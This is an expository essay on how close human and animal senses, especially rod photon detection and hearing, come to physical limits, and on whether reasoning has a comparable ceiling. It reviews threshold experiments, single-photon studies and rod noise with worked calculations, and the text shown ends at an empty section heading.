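# Senses near physical limits, and whether human thought has a comparable ceiling

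## The comparison between senses and thought, and the terms it needs

Physicists have compared sense organs with the limits of physics since the nineteenth century, and some organs work close to those limits. Rod cells in the eye respond to single photons, the smallest units of light, and bacteria follow chemical traces so faint that the random arrival of molecules makes them hard to measure. Nobody has shown that reasoning comes similarly close to a physical limit.

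In this comparison, a physical limit is the best performance the laws of physics allow on a stated task, given the signal, the time and the size of the device. A hard ceiling is a level of performance that no change of design could exceed with stated resources. Some writers on artificial intelligence believe that human intelligence is far below any hard ceiling. Evidence from the senses seems to support this view, because if evolution had pushed thought to its limit, as it pushed some senses, measurements should show it.

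### The argument and the people behind it

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Natural selection brought some senses close to their physical limits.
2. A faculty at its limit would show measurable signs of being there.
3. Human thought shows no such signs.
4. So human thought is probably not at a hard ceiling.

Strictly, the conclusion needs only the claims that limits leave signs and that thought shows none of these signs. The famous sensory cases support it by providing evidence that living tissue can reach a limit and that experimenters can tell when it has. If these cases turned out weaker than their reputation suggests, it would be much less clear that anyone could recognise a faculty at its limit.

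William Bialek, a physicist at Princeton University, has generalised from the sensory cases. In *Thinking about the brain* (Bialek, 2002), he argued that perception in several cases approaches limits set by noise at the sensory input, and asked whether optimisation could be a principle for explaining neural circuits. He stated the thesis most clearly in *Ambitions for theory in the physics of life* (Bialek, 2024), arguing that because organisms can perform close to what the laws of physics allow, a theorist may assume near-optimal performance and derive the mechanism from it, instead of fitting dozens of unknown parameters to data.

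The insect eye shows how such a derivation works. Each receptor receives light through its own small lens. On a head of radius R, lenses of width d divide the view into pixels of angle d/R, so smaller lenses give a finer picture. But smaller lenses also blur the picture more, because light spreads when it passes through a small opening (diffraction). This blurs each pixel by an angle of about λ/d, where λ is the wavelength. The best compromise makes the two angles equal, which gives d = √(λR), a formula with no adjustable parameter. Bialek (2026) recounts in *Optimization principles, revisited* that the physiologist Horace Barlow searched the drawers of a Cambridge museum for insects with heads of different sizes, and found that lens size does grow with the square root of head radius.

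According to Bialek, anyone who claims that an organism maximises some quantity X must define X mathematically, work out what stops X from growing without bound, and then measure X against that bound. For reasoning, the definition is already a problem. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* describes intelligence as hard to measure and even to define. Thought may therefore show no signs of a limit only because nobody has known how to test for one.

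The sensory side of the comparison also has weak points. Photon-counting cells are among the most metabolically active in the body, and Bialek concedes that nobody can weigh their energy use against the benefit of seeing in the dark. Evolutionary theory therefore doesn't clearly predict whether selection should produce such cells, so the thesis has to rest on measurement. Bialek (2015), in *Perspectives on theory at the interface of physics and biology*, left open whether the celebrated cases are isolated or typical. He also warned there that direct tests in human perception are fewer than one might like, because experimenters can rarely calibrate the noise at the input to the human visual system.

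Perceptual decisions, unlike receptor cells, often fall short of the best possible performance. Lee, Turek and Tanrıkulu (2025), in *Beyond Suboptimality*, attribute this to tasks that people can get by on with little attention to the stimulus, so they neglect information they would need to make better decisions. If they are right, this also complicates the assessment of thought, since a poor score on a reasoning test may also reflect people saving effort.

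That other half comes from writers on machine intelligence. *Plenty of Room Above Us*, a chapter of an online book, argues that human ability is "not a natural plateau for intelligence", and *Human-level is not the limit* presents humans as merely the first generally intelligent system that worked. Sceptics include the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who in *The Technium* lists the idea that intelligence can expand without limit among assumptions that rest on no evidence. But the claim at issue here is weaker than that idea, because intelligence could have a ceiling far above the human level.

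None of these writers states the whole numbered argument, which joins claims that different people made for different purposes. In 2002 Bialek hoped to extend the same mathematics to learning and cognition, which is nearly the opposite of contrasting the senses with thought. The writers on machine intelligence argue from the constraints under which evolution worked. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) quotes the closest thing to an explicit contrast, a passage by the roboticist Hans Moravec. In Moravec's view, the sensory and motor parts of the brain hold a billion years of experience, while abstract thought is "a new trick", perhaps less than 100,000 years old. But Moravec was comparing ages. A young faculty may have had little time to improve, but its age doesn't show how much improvement was possible.

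### Signal, noise and the ideal observer

A signal is the part of the incoming light, sound or chemicals that depends on what an organism needs to know. Noise is variation that does not depend on it. At a party, a friend's voice is signal and the chatter of the other guests is noise.

Shot noise arises because light and molecules arrive in separate units, like raindrops. If steady rain lands on a paving stone at an average of a hundred drops a second, one second may bring ninety-two and the next a hundred and seven. For independent arrivals, the typical scatter is the square root of the average count, so counting a hundred drops gives the rate of rainfall with a typical error of about 10 per cent, and counting ten thousand reduces the error to 1 per cent. However well an instrument is made, it can reduce this error only by catching more drops or waiting longer.

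Thermal noise is random motion or signal caused by heat, with an energy of order kT, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. When an amplifier is turned up with nothing playing, part of the hiss is thermal noise from electrons jostling in its components. At body temperature, kT is about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A photon of green light has roughly ninety times that energy, which helps explain how a cell can detect single photons.

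Internal noise comes from the organism's own cells and circuits after the signal has arrived. It makes responses to the same signal vary, much as a loose spring makes a kitchen scale give different readings for the same bag of flour. Shot noise in the signal is part of the physical limit, while internal noise usually counts as part of the shortfall, although some of it also comes from heat and small numbers of molecules.

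An ideal observer is a mathematical model that makes the best possible use of the information available in a task. A card player who remembers every card dealt and works out the odds exactly comes close to one. The player still loses some hands, but nobody who had seen the same cards could do better on average.

Even an ideal observer makes errors, and some of them are systematic. Suppose an organism must estimate x from y = x + noise, where x and the noise both follow bell curves centred on zero. The best estimate of x is y × S/(S + N), where S is the variance of x and N is the variance of the noise. When the two variances are equal, the ideal observer reports half of what it measured, so it regularly underestimates large values. Bialek applies this to motion, where flies and people misjudge speed in similar ways when contrast is low, and some of those errors may be part of the best available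 estimate. Likewise, someone must calculate what an ideal observer would have answered before a bias in human judgement can show that judgement is far from its limit.

Efficiency is actual performance divided by the performance of the ideal observer, or by the physical limit. If a car goes 15 kilometres on a litre of fuel and the best possible car would go 20, its efficiency is 75 per cent.

A neuron called H1, which responds to wide-field motion in the fly's visual brain, gives a worked case. Bialek and the biophysicist Rob de Ruyter van Steveninck moved a pattern in front of a fly by either 0.12 or 0.24 degrees. From a single response of H1 they could tell which step had occurred about 75 per cent of the time. The difference of 0.12 degrees is about a tenth of the spacing between the eye's receptors, which sounds as if the fly had beaten physics. It had not, because H1 pools about a thousand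 receptors. The ratio of signal to noise is roughly

SNR ≈ N × (δθ/φ)² × C² × Rτ

where N is the number of receptors, δθ the movement, φ the angle of blur, C the contrast of the pattern, R the rate at which each receptor counts photons and τ the time available. In the experiment C²Rτ was close to 1, so the signal should equal the noise when δθ is about φ/30, or 0.04 degrees. The neuron came within a factor of four of that rough figure. A fuller calculation from the measured noise of the receptors, as Bialek reports, puts it within a factor of two of the optimum for the first 30 milliseconds or so of the response.

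"A factor of two" is ambiguous unless the quantity being compared is stated. In the formula, the ratio grows with the square of the angle but only in proportion to the number of photons. An observer that needs twice the ideal observer's angle therefore does as well as an ideal observer that receives a quarter of the light. Its efficiency can correctly be given as 50 per cent by angle or 25 per cent by photons.

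### Three meanings of "at the limit"

People who say a faculty is "at the limit" may mean that it has reached the limit set by physics. They may mean that it is the best that living cells can build, given their materials, their energy supply and the need to grow from an egg. Or they may mean that it is at a local optimum, where no small change would improve it but a quite different design might do better.

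A sensor can be at a local optimum and still be far from the physical limit. In an invented example, an animal has a layer of light-sensitive pigment whose only job is to report a faint flash of 1,000 photons on average. A perfect counter would catch them all, with a scatter of √1,000, so the physical limit is a signal about 32 times the noise. The animal's pigment also produces false events from heat, and a thicker layer produces more of them. At its present thickness, the layer catches 727 photons and adds 11,700 false events, which gives a scatter of about 111 and a signal 6.5 times the noise. At half the thickness, the ratio falls to 6.0 because the layer misses too many photons. At double the thickness, it falls to 5.9 because there are too many false events. The present thickness is therefore a local optimum, but the sensor reaches only a fifth of the physical limit.

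Now suppose that cells could also make a second pigment with a hundredth of the false events, but that every molecule intermediate between the two pigments is insensitive to light. A layer of the second pigment could catch 939 photons with 252 false events, for a ratio of 27. If no cell could make anything better, this layer would be the best that cells can build, but selection that works by small improvements would never reach it.

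The insect eye is a real example of this. For a head with a radius of 1 millimetre, the formula gives lenses about 22 micrometres wide and a blur of about 1.3 degrees. A single lens 1 millimetre wide would cut the diffraction blur to about 0.03 degrees. When biologists say that an insect sees close to the diffraction limit, they mean the limit for an eye made of many small lenses.

How often selection gets stuck depends on how performance varies with the details of a design. If performance had many separate peaks, small steps would usually end on a minor one, and slight variation in the parts would ruin even the best design. Real nervous systems vary a great deal, and critics have taken this as evidence against optimality. Bauer, Bialek and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization and variability can coexist*, tested that inference by calculation in five systems, from light receptors to artificial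 neural networks. In each system, many combinations of parameters could change near the best setting with hardly any effect on performance. Receptors scattered at random across a retina, for instance, gathered only slightly less information than receptors in a perfect lattice. In a model of a rhythm-making circuit in the crab, some combinations of parameters could vary a hundred thousand times as much as others with the same effect on performance.

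So two brains may differ widely in their wiring while both work near their best, which makes variation in wiring poor evidence that thought is far from a limit. But Bauer and colleagues fixed the type of design and varied only its parameters, so their result doesn't show whether another type would do better.

The same distinctions settle part of the dispute about intelligence. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* reports research suggesting that adding neurons, or speeding up the exchange of information between them, would soon run into physical limits. Those limits apply to what cells can build, while the writers on machine intelligence consider devices made of any material. Both sides could be right, because human thought could be near the ceiling for neurons and far below the ceiling for matter in general. A claim that thought is near its ceiling therefore needs to specify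 which resources it assumes.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Evidence on the senses and on thought comes mostly from different kinds of study, which use different units. A recurring measure for thought is throughput, the number of bits per second that pass from a person's input to chosen behaviour. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) estimates it at about 10. A low rate describes the resources used, and is evidence about a limit only when compared with a calculated bound for the same task.

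| Kind of evidence | What investigators do | What it can show in principle |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold experiments | Find the faintest light or sound that a person detects | How little the whole chain from sense organ to answer loses, though not where the losses occur |
| Recordings from receptor cells | Measure one cell's response to a known stimulus | How close the first stage comes to shot noise or thermal noise, but not how well the brain uses the result |
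| Whole-organism measurements | Compare a bacterium's steering or an insect's flight with a calculated bound | Whether good parts add up to good performance |
| Ideal-observer experiments | Set a task of perception or judgement with a calculable best score | Efficiency for senses and thought on one scale |
| Information rate and energy use | Estimate the brain's throughput and power consumption | Distance from a physical bound, if the bound applies to the same task |
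| Comparisons with perfect play, machines and other people | Set human scores beside higher ones | That typical human performance is below what is possible on that task, though the better performer may use other resources |

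## Threshold experiments on seeing and hearing

The oldest evidence that human senses work near a physical limit comes from experiments in which people sat in dark or silent rooms and reported the faintest light or sound they could notice. To tell whether a sense has reached a limit, experimenters also need to know how much noise an ideal observer would face in the same task, and they have found this much harder to establish than the threshold.

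### The energy of a barely audible sound

Bergevin, Freeman and Coffin (2025), in *How Exceptional Is the Ear?*, derive the energy of the faintest audible sound. Between about 1 and 4 kilohertz, where human hearing is most sensitive, the faintest audible tone has a pressure p of about 2 × 10⁻⁵ newtons per square metre. The intensity of a sound is p²/z, where z, the acoustic impedance of air, is about 400 in standard units, so the tone carries about 10⁻¹² watts per square metre. An eardrum of about half a square centimetre receives 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ watts. If the ear collects sound for 0.2 seconds before the listener notices it, the total energy is 10⁻¹⁷ joules, or roughly 2,000 kT.

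The same pressure, p, determines how far the air moves. In a sound wave of wavelength λ, the air moves back and forth by A = pλ/(2πB), where B is the stiffness of air against compression, about 1.4 × 10⁵ newtons per square metre. At 1 kilohertz, the wavelength is 34 centimetres and A is about 8 picometres (a picometre is a trillionth of a metre). At 4 kilohertz, A is about 2 picometres. Laser measurements suggest that the eardrum moves by about 1 picometre at threshold, a hundredth of the diameter of a hydrogen atom.

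Neither figure shows that the ear is at a physical limit. An eardrum can move by less than the width of an atom because its position is an average over an enormous number of atoms. An ideal receiver that knew exactly which tone to expect could in principle detect it with a few kT of energy, so 2,000 kT taken alone would put the ear's threshold hundreds of times above that ideal. The real gap may be much smaller, since some of the energy never reaches the sensory cells and a listener rarely knows exactly what is coming. Calculating a proper bound would require knowing the noise at each stage.

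For similar reasons, Bergevin and colleagues rate as "unclear" the popular claim that the ear detects signals below the thermal noise. The claim is based on comparing a faint tone with the thermal motion of a single hair cell, but a listener uses signals from many cells over many cycles of the tone.

A barely visible flash carries a similar amount of energy. Early in the twentieth century the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz realised that such a flash delivers about 100 photons to the front of the eye, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules. A flash that averages 100 photons varies by about ten from one occasion to the next, and experimenters can use this variation to work out how many photons a person needs to see it. They can't do the same with sound, because its quanta at 3 kilohertz are so small that the faintest audible tone contains about five trillion of them, and random variation in that number is negligible.

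### Counting photons from the shape of a curve

Lorentz's figure did not show how many of the hundred photons have any effect. The eye scatters and absorbs much of the light before it reaches the rods, and direct estimates of the fraction that the rods absorb range from 10 to 30 per cent. At Columbia University in 1942, Selig Hecht, Simon Shlaer and Maurice Pirenne got around this uncertainty by showing people brief flashes of different brightness, after a long wait in the dark, and recording how often each person reported seeing one. How often people reported a flash rose gradually with brightness, from almost never to almost always. The researchers attributed this gradual rise to variation in the number of photons, which differs from flash to flash even when the average brightness is fixed.

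Suppose that a person sees a flash whenever the rods absorb at least K photons, and that the flash produces m absorptions on average. The chance of seeing it is then

P(seeing) = Σ e⁻ᵐ mⁿ / n!, summed over every n from K upwards.

If a person sees a flash only when at least six photons are absorbed (K = 6), the chance of seeing it is about 8 per cent at a mean of 3 absorbed photons, 55 per cent at 6 and 98 per cent at 12.

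Hecht and his colleagues did not know m. They knew only the brightness of the flash, to which m is proportional. But if brightness is plotted on a logarithmic scale, the unknown constant merely slides the curve sideways. The shape depends on K alone. Small counts vary more in proportion to their size, so a low threshold gives a shallower curve, as a comparison of two thresholds shows:

| Brightness of the flash | Chance of seeing if K = 6 | Chance of seeing if K = 2 |
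|---|---|---|
| Half the reference | 8% | 24% |
| Reference | 55% | 55% |
| Twice the reference | 98% | 88% |

The curves that Hecht's team measured fitted a threshold of 5 to 7 photons, and a separate calculation supported this. The seven observers needed between 54 and 148 photons at the cornea, the front surface of the eye, to see 60 per cent of the flashes. Given the 1942 estimates of how much light is lost inside the eye, that meant 5 to 14 photons at the retina.

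The flash covered about 500 rods. If six photons land at random among them, the chance that any rod catches two is only about 3 per cent, so a person who sees the flash must have rods that respond to a single photon. Hecht's team could infer this decades before anyone recorded such a response.

But a perfect detector would need only one photon, so the result raised the question of why people need six when their rods can signal just one.

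### False alarms and cold toads

In the Netherlands, H. A. van der Velden made similar measurements at about the same time and found a threshold of 2 photons. Horace Barlow explained the discrepancy in 1956. Rods sometimes signal a photon in complete darkness, because heat can change a pigment molecule the same way light does. To avoid false reports, an observer must therefore require a number of signals that darkness alone rarely produces before reporting a flash. Hecht's team included trials without a flash and wanted no false reports on them, which pushed their observers to require more signals. Van der Velden tolerated some false reports, so his observers could report a flash after fewer signals.

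Suppose that the patch of retina produces an average of ten dark events in the time over which it pools light, roughly the number in Barlow's model. An observer who says yes only when dark events and absorbed photons total 19 or more will give a false report on fewer than 1 per cent of blanks, and will need about 10 absorbed photons to see 60 per cent of flashes. If the same observer says yes at a total of 12 or more, false reports rise to 30 per cent of blanks, but the apparent threshold falls to 2.5 absorbed photons, a quarter of its previous value, with no change in the eye.

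Teich, Prucnal and colleagues (1982), in *Multiplication noise in the human visual system at threshold*, found a trade-off of about this size. They repeated Hecht's experiment with a laser and four men, and in some sessions asked the men to be more daring. To see 60 per cent of flashes, the men needed 147 photons at the cornea when they gave false reports on 1 per cent of blanks, but only 34 when they gave false reports on 33 per cent. Extrapolating from a model fitted to these data, Teich and colleagues deduced that the men could report a single photon at the retina 60 per cent of the time if they also reported a flash on 55 per cent of blanks. In that sense people can "see" one photon, but their reports would barely distinguish a flash from a blank.

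On Barlow's account, photon statistics and heat in the pigment might explain the whole human threshold. The behavioural data are consistent with this but don't prove it. Field, Sampath and Rieke (2005), in *Retinal Processing Near Absolute Threshold*, showed that quite different accounts fit the same curves. When they assumed that 11 per cent of the photons at the cornea count towards seeing, instead of 5 per cent, the data implied a threshold about 4.5 times as high and about three times as much dark noise. If the figure is 5 per cent, the retina adds almost no noise to the rods' signals, though it may ignore half of the photons they absorb. If it is 11 per cent, there is more noise than the rods alone could produce. Estimates of the dark noise from behaviour ran from 0.002 to 0.03 false events per rod per second, far too wide a range to identify the source.

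A stronger test is to change the noise and see whether behaviour changes too. This is hard to do with people but easier with toads, because they are cold-blooded. As Bialek describes the work in *Low retinal noise in animals with low body temperature allows high visual sensitivity*, Aho and colleagues (1988) got toads to strike with their tongues at small worm-like objects in very dim light, and varied the animals' temperature. If heat in the pigment sets the limit, colder toads should see better, although cold might also make them clumsier. The toads did become more reliable as they cooled, down to the temperature at which they stopped striking.

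The improvement matched the fall in dark noise that other researchers had recorded from toad rods. This match is stronger evidence than the improvement alone, because cooling could also have reduced noise in other cells. Bialek concludes that noise at the input, rather than inefficiency in the brain, limits the toad's vision in dim light. The evidence for toads is good, but the case for people still rests largely on curves that have more than one explanation.

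A toad's retina also responds more slowly in the dark. At dusk-like light levels, toads struck where a moving target had been a moment earlier. In much dimmer light, where the delay should have made them miss completely, they held back for the first few trials and then struck accurately. Bialek infers that they had learned how fast the target moved and corrected for the delay. If so, good performance near the limit of vision depends on learning as well as on counting photons.

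### Tests with one photon at a time

An ordinary lamp cannot be used to test whether a person can see a single photon, because a flash that delivers one photon on average delivers two or more about a quarter of the time. Tinsley, Molodtsov and colleagues (2016), in *Direct detection of a single photon by humans*, instead used a crystal that occasionally converts one photon of laser light into a pair. When a camera detected one photon of the pair, the experimenters knew that the other was heading towards the observer's eye.

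Tinsley and colleagues tested three men in their twenties. In each trial a man heard two sounds 800 milliseconds apart, said which of them had come with a photon, and rated his confidence from 1 to 3. The team ran 30,767 trials, and in 2,420 of them the camera registered exactly one photon. In those trials the men were right 51.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing (P = 0.0545, just short of the usual standard for significance). In the 242 trials they rated with the highest confidence, they were right 60 per cent of the time (P = 0.001). The team concluded that people can detect a single photon.

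A score close to 50 per cent does not in itself count against the result. The apparatus delivered a photon to the cornea in only about 20 per cent of the selected trials, and the team estimated that about 30 per cent of those photons produced a signal in the retina. So only about 6 per cent of the selected trials contained a signal. A participant who answered correctly whenever there was a signal and guessed the rest of the time would have scored only about 53 per cent.

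The team also found that the men scored higher, at 56 per cent, when the camera had registered another photon within the previous ten seconds. The team suggested that one photon briefly makes the visual system more sensitive to the next. Without a recent photon, the men scored 51.0 per cent overall, which the team could not distinguish from chance, though their high-confidence answers were still right 59 per cent of the time.

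In a doctoral thesis at the University of Illinois, *Testing the Limits of Human Vision with Quantum States of Light*, Holmes (2017) objected to the statistics. The P value of 0.0545 came from a one-tailed test, which counts only scores above 50 per cent as evidence. A two-tailed test gave 0.11. The obvious comparison was with the thousands of trials in which the camera had registered no photon. The men were right in 50.5 per cent of those, not significantly different from the 51.6 per cent they scored when it had registered one (P = 0.29).

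Holmes's most damaging point is that the men did too well on the high-confidence trials. She estimated that only about 20 of the 242 contained a signal from the retina. If the men had got all 20 right and half of the rest, they would have scored 54 per cent, and under more realistic assumptions Holmes put the maximum near 52.6 per cent. The observed 60 per cent is therefore more likely to be a chance fluctuation than a measure of sensitivity. The men also gave the top rating to many empty trials, which weakens Tinsley and colleagues' argument that high confidence picks out trials in which the eye received a photon, though the argument is reasonable in principle.

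In her pilot work, Holmes gave four people flashes that averaged 30 photons at the cornea, or about three absorbed by the rods if the eye catches 10 per cent. At least one photon should have been absorbed in 95 per cent of trials. If every absorbed photon had produced a correct answer, the observers would have scored about 97 per cent. Over 1,450 trials they scored 54 per cent, which is significantly better than chance but far below 97 per cent. So most single-photon signals do not lead to a correct choice, although a few may.

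Holmes calculated that, with the Illinois light source, a person who noticed every signal from the rods would score 51.9 per cent, and that an experiment would need about 7,140 trials to distinguish this score reliably from chance. If the person noticed only half of the signals, the experiment would need about 28,000 trials, and a proper control group would quadruple that number. In *Testing the limits of human vision with quantum states of light* (2018), the Illinois group still considered it likely that people can see single photons.

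The best evidence against the 2016 result comes from a Finnish group. In *Primate retina trades single-photon detection for high-fidelity contrast encoding*, Kilpeläinen, Westö and colleagues (2024) report that they repeated the experiment almost exactly, with more trials and more flashes near threshold, and that their observers did no better than chance with single photons. But they describe the experiment in only a few sentences, without trial numbers or error margins, and cite a paper in preparation by Jussi Tiihonen and colleagues that does not appear to have been published. Until it is, nobody else can judge how small an effect the experiment could have detected.

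A third group, at Leiden University, is preparing a test. In *Alignment conditions of the human eye for few-photon vision experiments*, Van der Reep and Löffler (2026) describe the 2016 result as challenged and calculate that experimenters should aim their flashes about 12.6 degrees below the line of sight, where rods are densest. Tinsley's team had aimed 23 degrees to the side. The Leiden group also proposes to show observers many kinds of faint light, each precisely known, and to use their answers to work out how likely a person is to respond to exactly one photon, exactly two, and so on. It has not yet reported results from human observers. In *One photon in a sea of darkness*, Vanderleek's (2025) article for a Leiden newspaper, Wolfgang Löffler said he did not know what to expect, because whatever suppresses false signals from the rods may also suppress a real photon.

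### Detecting a flash and comparing two flashes

Kilpeläinen and colleagues found evidence for this kind of suppression in a different experiment, which they did publish in full. Five observers saw two intervals in each trial. In the detection task, one interval contained a faint flash and the other was dark, and the observer said which had the flash. In the discrimination task, both contained a flash, and the observer said which was brighter. Because observers had to choose an interval, they could not lower their threshold by saying yes more often. For each task, the team measured how much extra light an observer needed to be right 75 per cent of the time.

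All five observers needed less additional light to notice a difference when a faint flash was already present than to detect a flash in the dark. If the visual system simply added up photons and noise, detection would be easier, because shot noise grows with the count. Two extra photons should then be easier to notice against darkness than on top of a flash of twenty. The observers' average discrimination came close to the limit set by photon statistics, but their detection was far from it.

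A threshold inside the visual system would explain this. For example, a circuit might pass on nothing until it has received six events, two of which come from noise on average. A flash of two photons brings the total to about four, so nothing gets through. But if both intervals already contain a flash of four photons, the total is about six, and each additional photon changes the output.

To find where the threshold lies, the team recorded from ganglion cells, which carry signals from the eye to the brain, in retinas taken from macaque monkeys. ON cells fire more when light increases, and OFF cells fire less. The team calculated how well an ideal observer could do both tasks from the cells' electrical pulses alone. The 11 OFF cells behaved like simple adders, with better detection than discrimination. The 54 ON cells showed the human pattern and approached the limit in discrimination. The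 human observers discriminated better than an ideal observer could from a single OFF cell, and slightly worse than it could from an ON cell. The team concluded that people rely on ON cells for these tasks.

In the model that best fitted the ON cells, each cell draws on three groups of about 2,000 rods, and a group passes on a signal only when at least two photon responses coincide. To fit the human results, the team had to add a second threshold somewhere in the brain. The signal from a single photon would then usually be lost before it could affect a person's answer. But a dark event could sometimes supply the second response, so the model allows a very small effect like the one Tinsley and colleagues reported.

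The cell recordings can be used to estimate how efficiently the cells detect light. A noiseless counter would choose the right interval 75 per cent of the time with flashes averaging only 0.69 absorbed photons, because it would catch at least one photon in half the trials and guess correctly in half the rest. ON cells needed 6.7 photons and OFF cells 4.9, so they were about 10 and 14 per cent efficient, measured by absorbed photons. But that benchmark leaves out dark noise. If each interval contained ten dark events, as in the example for Barlow's model, even an ideal counter would need about 3.3 photons. Heat in the pigment could therefore explain much of the shortfall in detection. It could not explain why people found discrimination easier than detection, which requires a threshold.

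The ON cells' threshold discards single photons, but it also removes noise, and the team found no significant difference in detection between ON cells and OFF cells, which have no such threshold. The threshold also makes the ON cells much better at telling two faint flashes apart. Kilpeläinen and colleagues conclude that evolution probably did not optimise human vision for seeing single photons. This is plausible, because an animal moving about at night needs to tell slightly brighter patches from slightly darker ones more often than it needs to notice an isolated photon. The experiment had only five observers, one of them an author, and used flashes at a single place in the visual field, but the effect was large and significant in every observer.

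Human vision thus looks nearly perfect in tests of discrimination but wastes most of the photons it absorbs in tests of detection. Similarly, a poor score on one test of any faculty is weak evidence that the faculty is far from its limit on the tasks it evolved for.

This argument is also easy to abuse, because someone who chooses the task after seeing where performance is best could make almost any sense look optimal. Bialek warned of a related danger in 2002, that the search for optimality might yield only a list of unrelated examples, each with its own theory. Threshold experiments can show that a sense loses very little on a particular task, but not that natural selection favoured animals for doing that task well.

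## Recordings from light-sensitive and sound-sensitive cells

Threshold experiments can't show where a signal gets lost, so physiologists record from the receptor cells themselves. These recordings show that a rod comes close to a physical limit in one respect, because it registers nearly every photon that activates its pigment. The evidence for hair cells, the sound-sensitive cells of the inner ear, is harder to interpret because nobody has measured all the noise that competes with a faint sound.

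### From one photon to an electric current

A rod contains a stack of hundreds or thousands of flat disks, and molecules of the pigment rhodopsin crowd the membrane of each disk. Every rhodopsin molecule holds a bent molecule of retinal, a relative of vitamin A. In the dark, sodium and calcium ions flow steadily into the cell through channels that a small molecule called cGMP keeps open. Caruso, Klaus and colleagues (2020), in *Position of rhodopsin photoisomerization on the disk surface*, describe how a photon interrupts this current:

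1. The photon straightens the retinal, which switches the rhodopsin molecule into an active form.
2. The active rhodopsin switches on molecules of transducin, a protein in the same membrane.
3. Transducin switches on an enzyme called phosphodiesterase.
4. The enzyme breaks down cGMP.
5. With less cGMP nearby, channels close, fewer ions enter and the voltage across the cell's membrane changes.

Baylor, Lamb and Yau (1979), in *Responses of retinal rods to single photons*, recorded the current from individual toad rods with a suction electrode, a fine glass tube that holds the light-sensitive end of one rod. When they repeated the same dim flash, the responses clustered around two sizes, zero and about 1 picoampere (a trillionth of an ampere). A current of 1 picoampere carries about six million elementary charges per second, which gives an idea of how strongly the rod amplifies the effect of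 a single photon.

The two clusters suggested that the response comes in units, and the team checked that each unit came from one photon. If a single photon is enough, the fraction of flashes that produce a response should be 1 − e⁻ᵐ, where m is the average number of rhodopsin molecules that a flash activates. At m = 0.1 this gives 9.5 per cent, compared with 0.5 per cent if a response needed two photons. The measured fractions fitted the single-photon formula, which directly supported Hecht's 1942 inference from human behaviour.

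The current of a toad rod fluctuates between responses with a standard deviation of about 0.1 picoamperes, according to *Phototransduction in Anuran Green Rods*, a study of frogs and toads. A photon therefore produces a signal roughly nine times the typical background fluctuation.

A good photon counter must also respond about equally to each photon, which is difficult when the response depends on a single molecule. The cell switches active rhodopsin off gradually, by attaching up to six or seven phosphate groups and then a blocking protein called arrestin. If rhodopsin switched off in one random step, the time it stayed active would vary from photon to photon by as much as its average. With seven random steps in sequence, each of equal average length, that time would vary by only 1/√7 of its average, or 38 per cent.

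The response also depends on where the photon lands. In a simulated salamander rod with smooth, round disks about 11 micrometres wide, Caruso and colleagues found that a photon landing at the centre of a disk produced a response little more than half as large as one landing at the rim, close to the channels. Real salamander disks have about 20 deep slits, and adding these to the model greatly reduced the variation early in the response. In mouse rods, which are only 1.4 micrometres wide, the landing place hardly mattered, and most of the variation came from the timing of the switch-off.

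### Signals in complete darkness

Rods produce two kinds of noise in complete darkness. Discrete noise is the false photon signals in Barlow's account. Continuous noise is a constant small fluctuation of the current. Bocchero and Pahlberg (2023), in *Origin of Discrete and Continuous Dark Noise in Rod Photoreceptors*, traced both to particular molecules by recording from mice that made less of one protein or another.

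Rods with the normal amount of rhodopsin produced 68 discrete events in 5,052 seconds, or 0.013 per second. Rods with half as much produced 39 in 5,965 seconds, about half the rate. With so few events, the ratio is uncertain by about 20 per cent, but it fits the long-held view that rhodopsin itself causes the events when heat straightens its retinal. A mouse rod contains about 70 million rhodopsin molecules, so each one misfires on average once in 170 years.

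The continuous noise did not change significantly in mice that made 40 per cent less transducin. In mice that made 30 per cent less phosphodiesterase, it rose from 0.42 to 0.75 square picoamperes. Having less of the enzyme that causes the noise can increase it because the effects of many enzyme molecules switching on and off at random largely average out. With fewer molecules, cGMP builds up between events and then drops sharply when one switches on. The two groups of normal mice also differed, at 0.24 and 0.42 square picoamperes, so the result depends on Bocchero and Pahlberg's comparison of each altered mouse with its own littermates.

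These figures correspond to standard deviations of about 0.5 and 0.65 picoamperes, several times the toad's 0.1. Part of the gap may come from a different recording method, but it is still a reason not to assume that mammals have the toad's comfortable margin.

Later cells can filter out much of the continuous noise because it differs in size and timing from a photon's signal. No filter can remove the discrete events caused by rhodopsin misfiring, because they are identical to a rod's responses to photons. The rate of misfiring is therefore a more fundamental limit on the rod than the continuous noise.

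That rate comes from rhodopsin's structure, not from a law of physics that applies to all light detectors. Rhodopsin evolved from the pigments in cones, the cells for daylight vision, and those pigments misfire about a thousand times as often. *Origin of the low thermal isomerization rate of rhodopsin chromophore* (Yanagawa, Kojima and colleagues, 2015) reports that two positions in the protein account for much of the difference. Giving a chicken cone pigment the amino acids that rhodopsin has at those positions made it misfire about 55 times less often, though still seven times as often as cattle rhodopsin.

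The two changes could apparently evolve one at a time. The lamprey, a jawless fish from an early branch of the vertebrates, has a rhodopsin with only one of the two amino acids, and it misfires at a rate between those of the chicken cone pigment and cattle rhodopsin. So a path of small improvements seems to have existed, and the rod did not get stuck at a poor local optimum. The stability may have had a drawback, because pigments that rarely misfire also stay active for longer after they absorb light. Yanagawa and colleagues suggest that this slows the eye's recovery from bright light. If they are right, a pigment that misfired even less might make an animal see worse overall.

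### Why the next cell discards real photons

Even a clear signal from one rod can disappear when a later cell combines it with the output of many others. Kilpeläinen and colleagues modelled groups of about 2,000 rods. If a cell simply added 2,000 currents, each with the toad's 0.1 picoamperes of noise, the total noise would be 0.1 × √2,000, or about 4.5 picoamperes, too large for the cell to detect the 1 picoampere produced by a single photon.

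The connection between a rod and the next cell, the rod bipolar cell, solves this problem by passing on large signals and suppressing small ones before the bipolar cell adds them together. According to lecture slides from the University of Washington, this connection is a nearly optimal way to read the rods in very dim light, even though it removes or greatly weakens most of their responses to single photons.

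An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose that a photon adds 1 unit to a rod's signal, that the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 units, and that at any moment one rod in a thousand has just absorbed a photon. A cutoff at 0.5 units lets through nearly every photon, but also about 23 false signals for each real one. A cutoff at 1 unit removes half of the photons, but the remaining real signals outnumber the false ones by about 16 to 1. Because photons are rare near the threshold of vision, the retina gains more from removing noise than it loses by discarding photons.

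Even an ideal observer with the same noisy rods would have to treat many real responses to photons as probable noise, so the retina isn't necessarily working badly if it passes on signals from few photons.

### Photons that the pigment never absorbs

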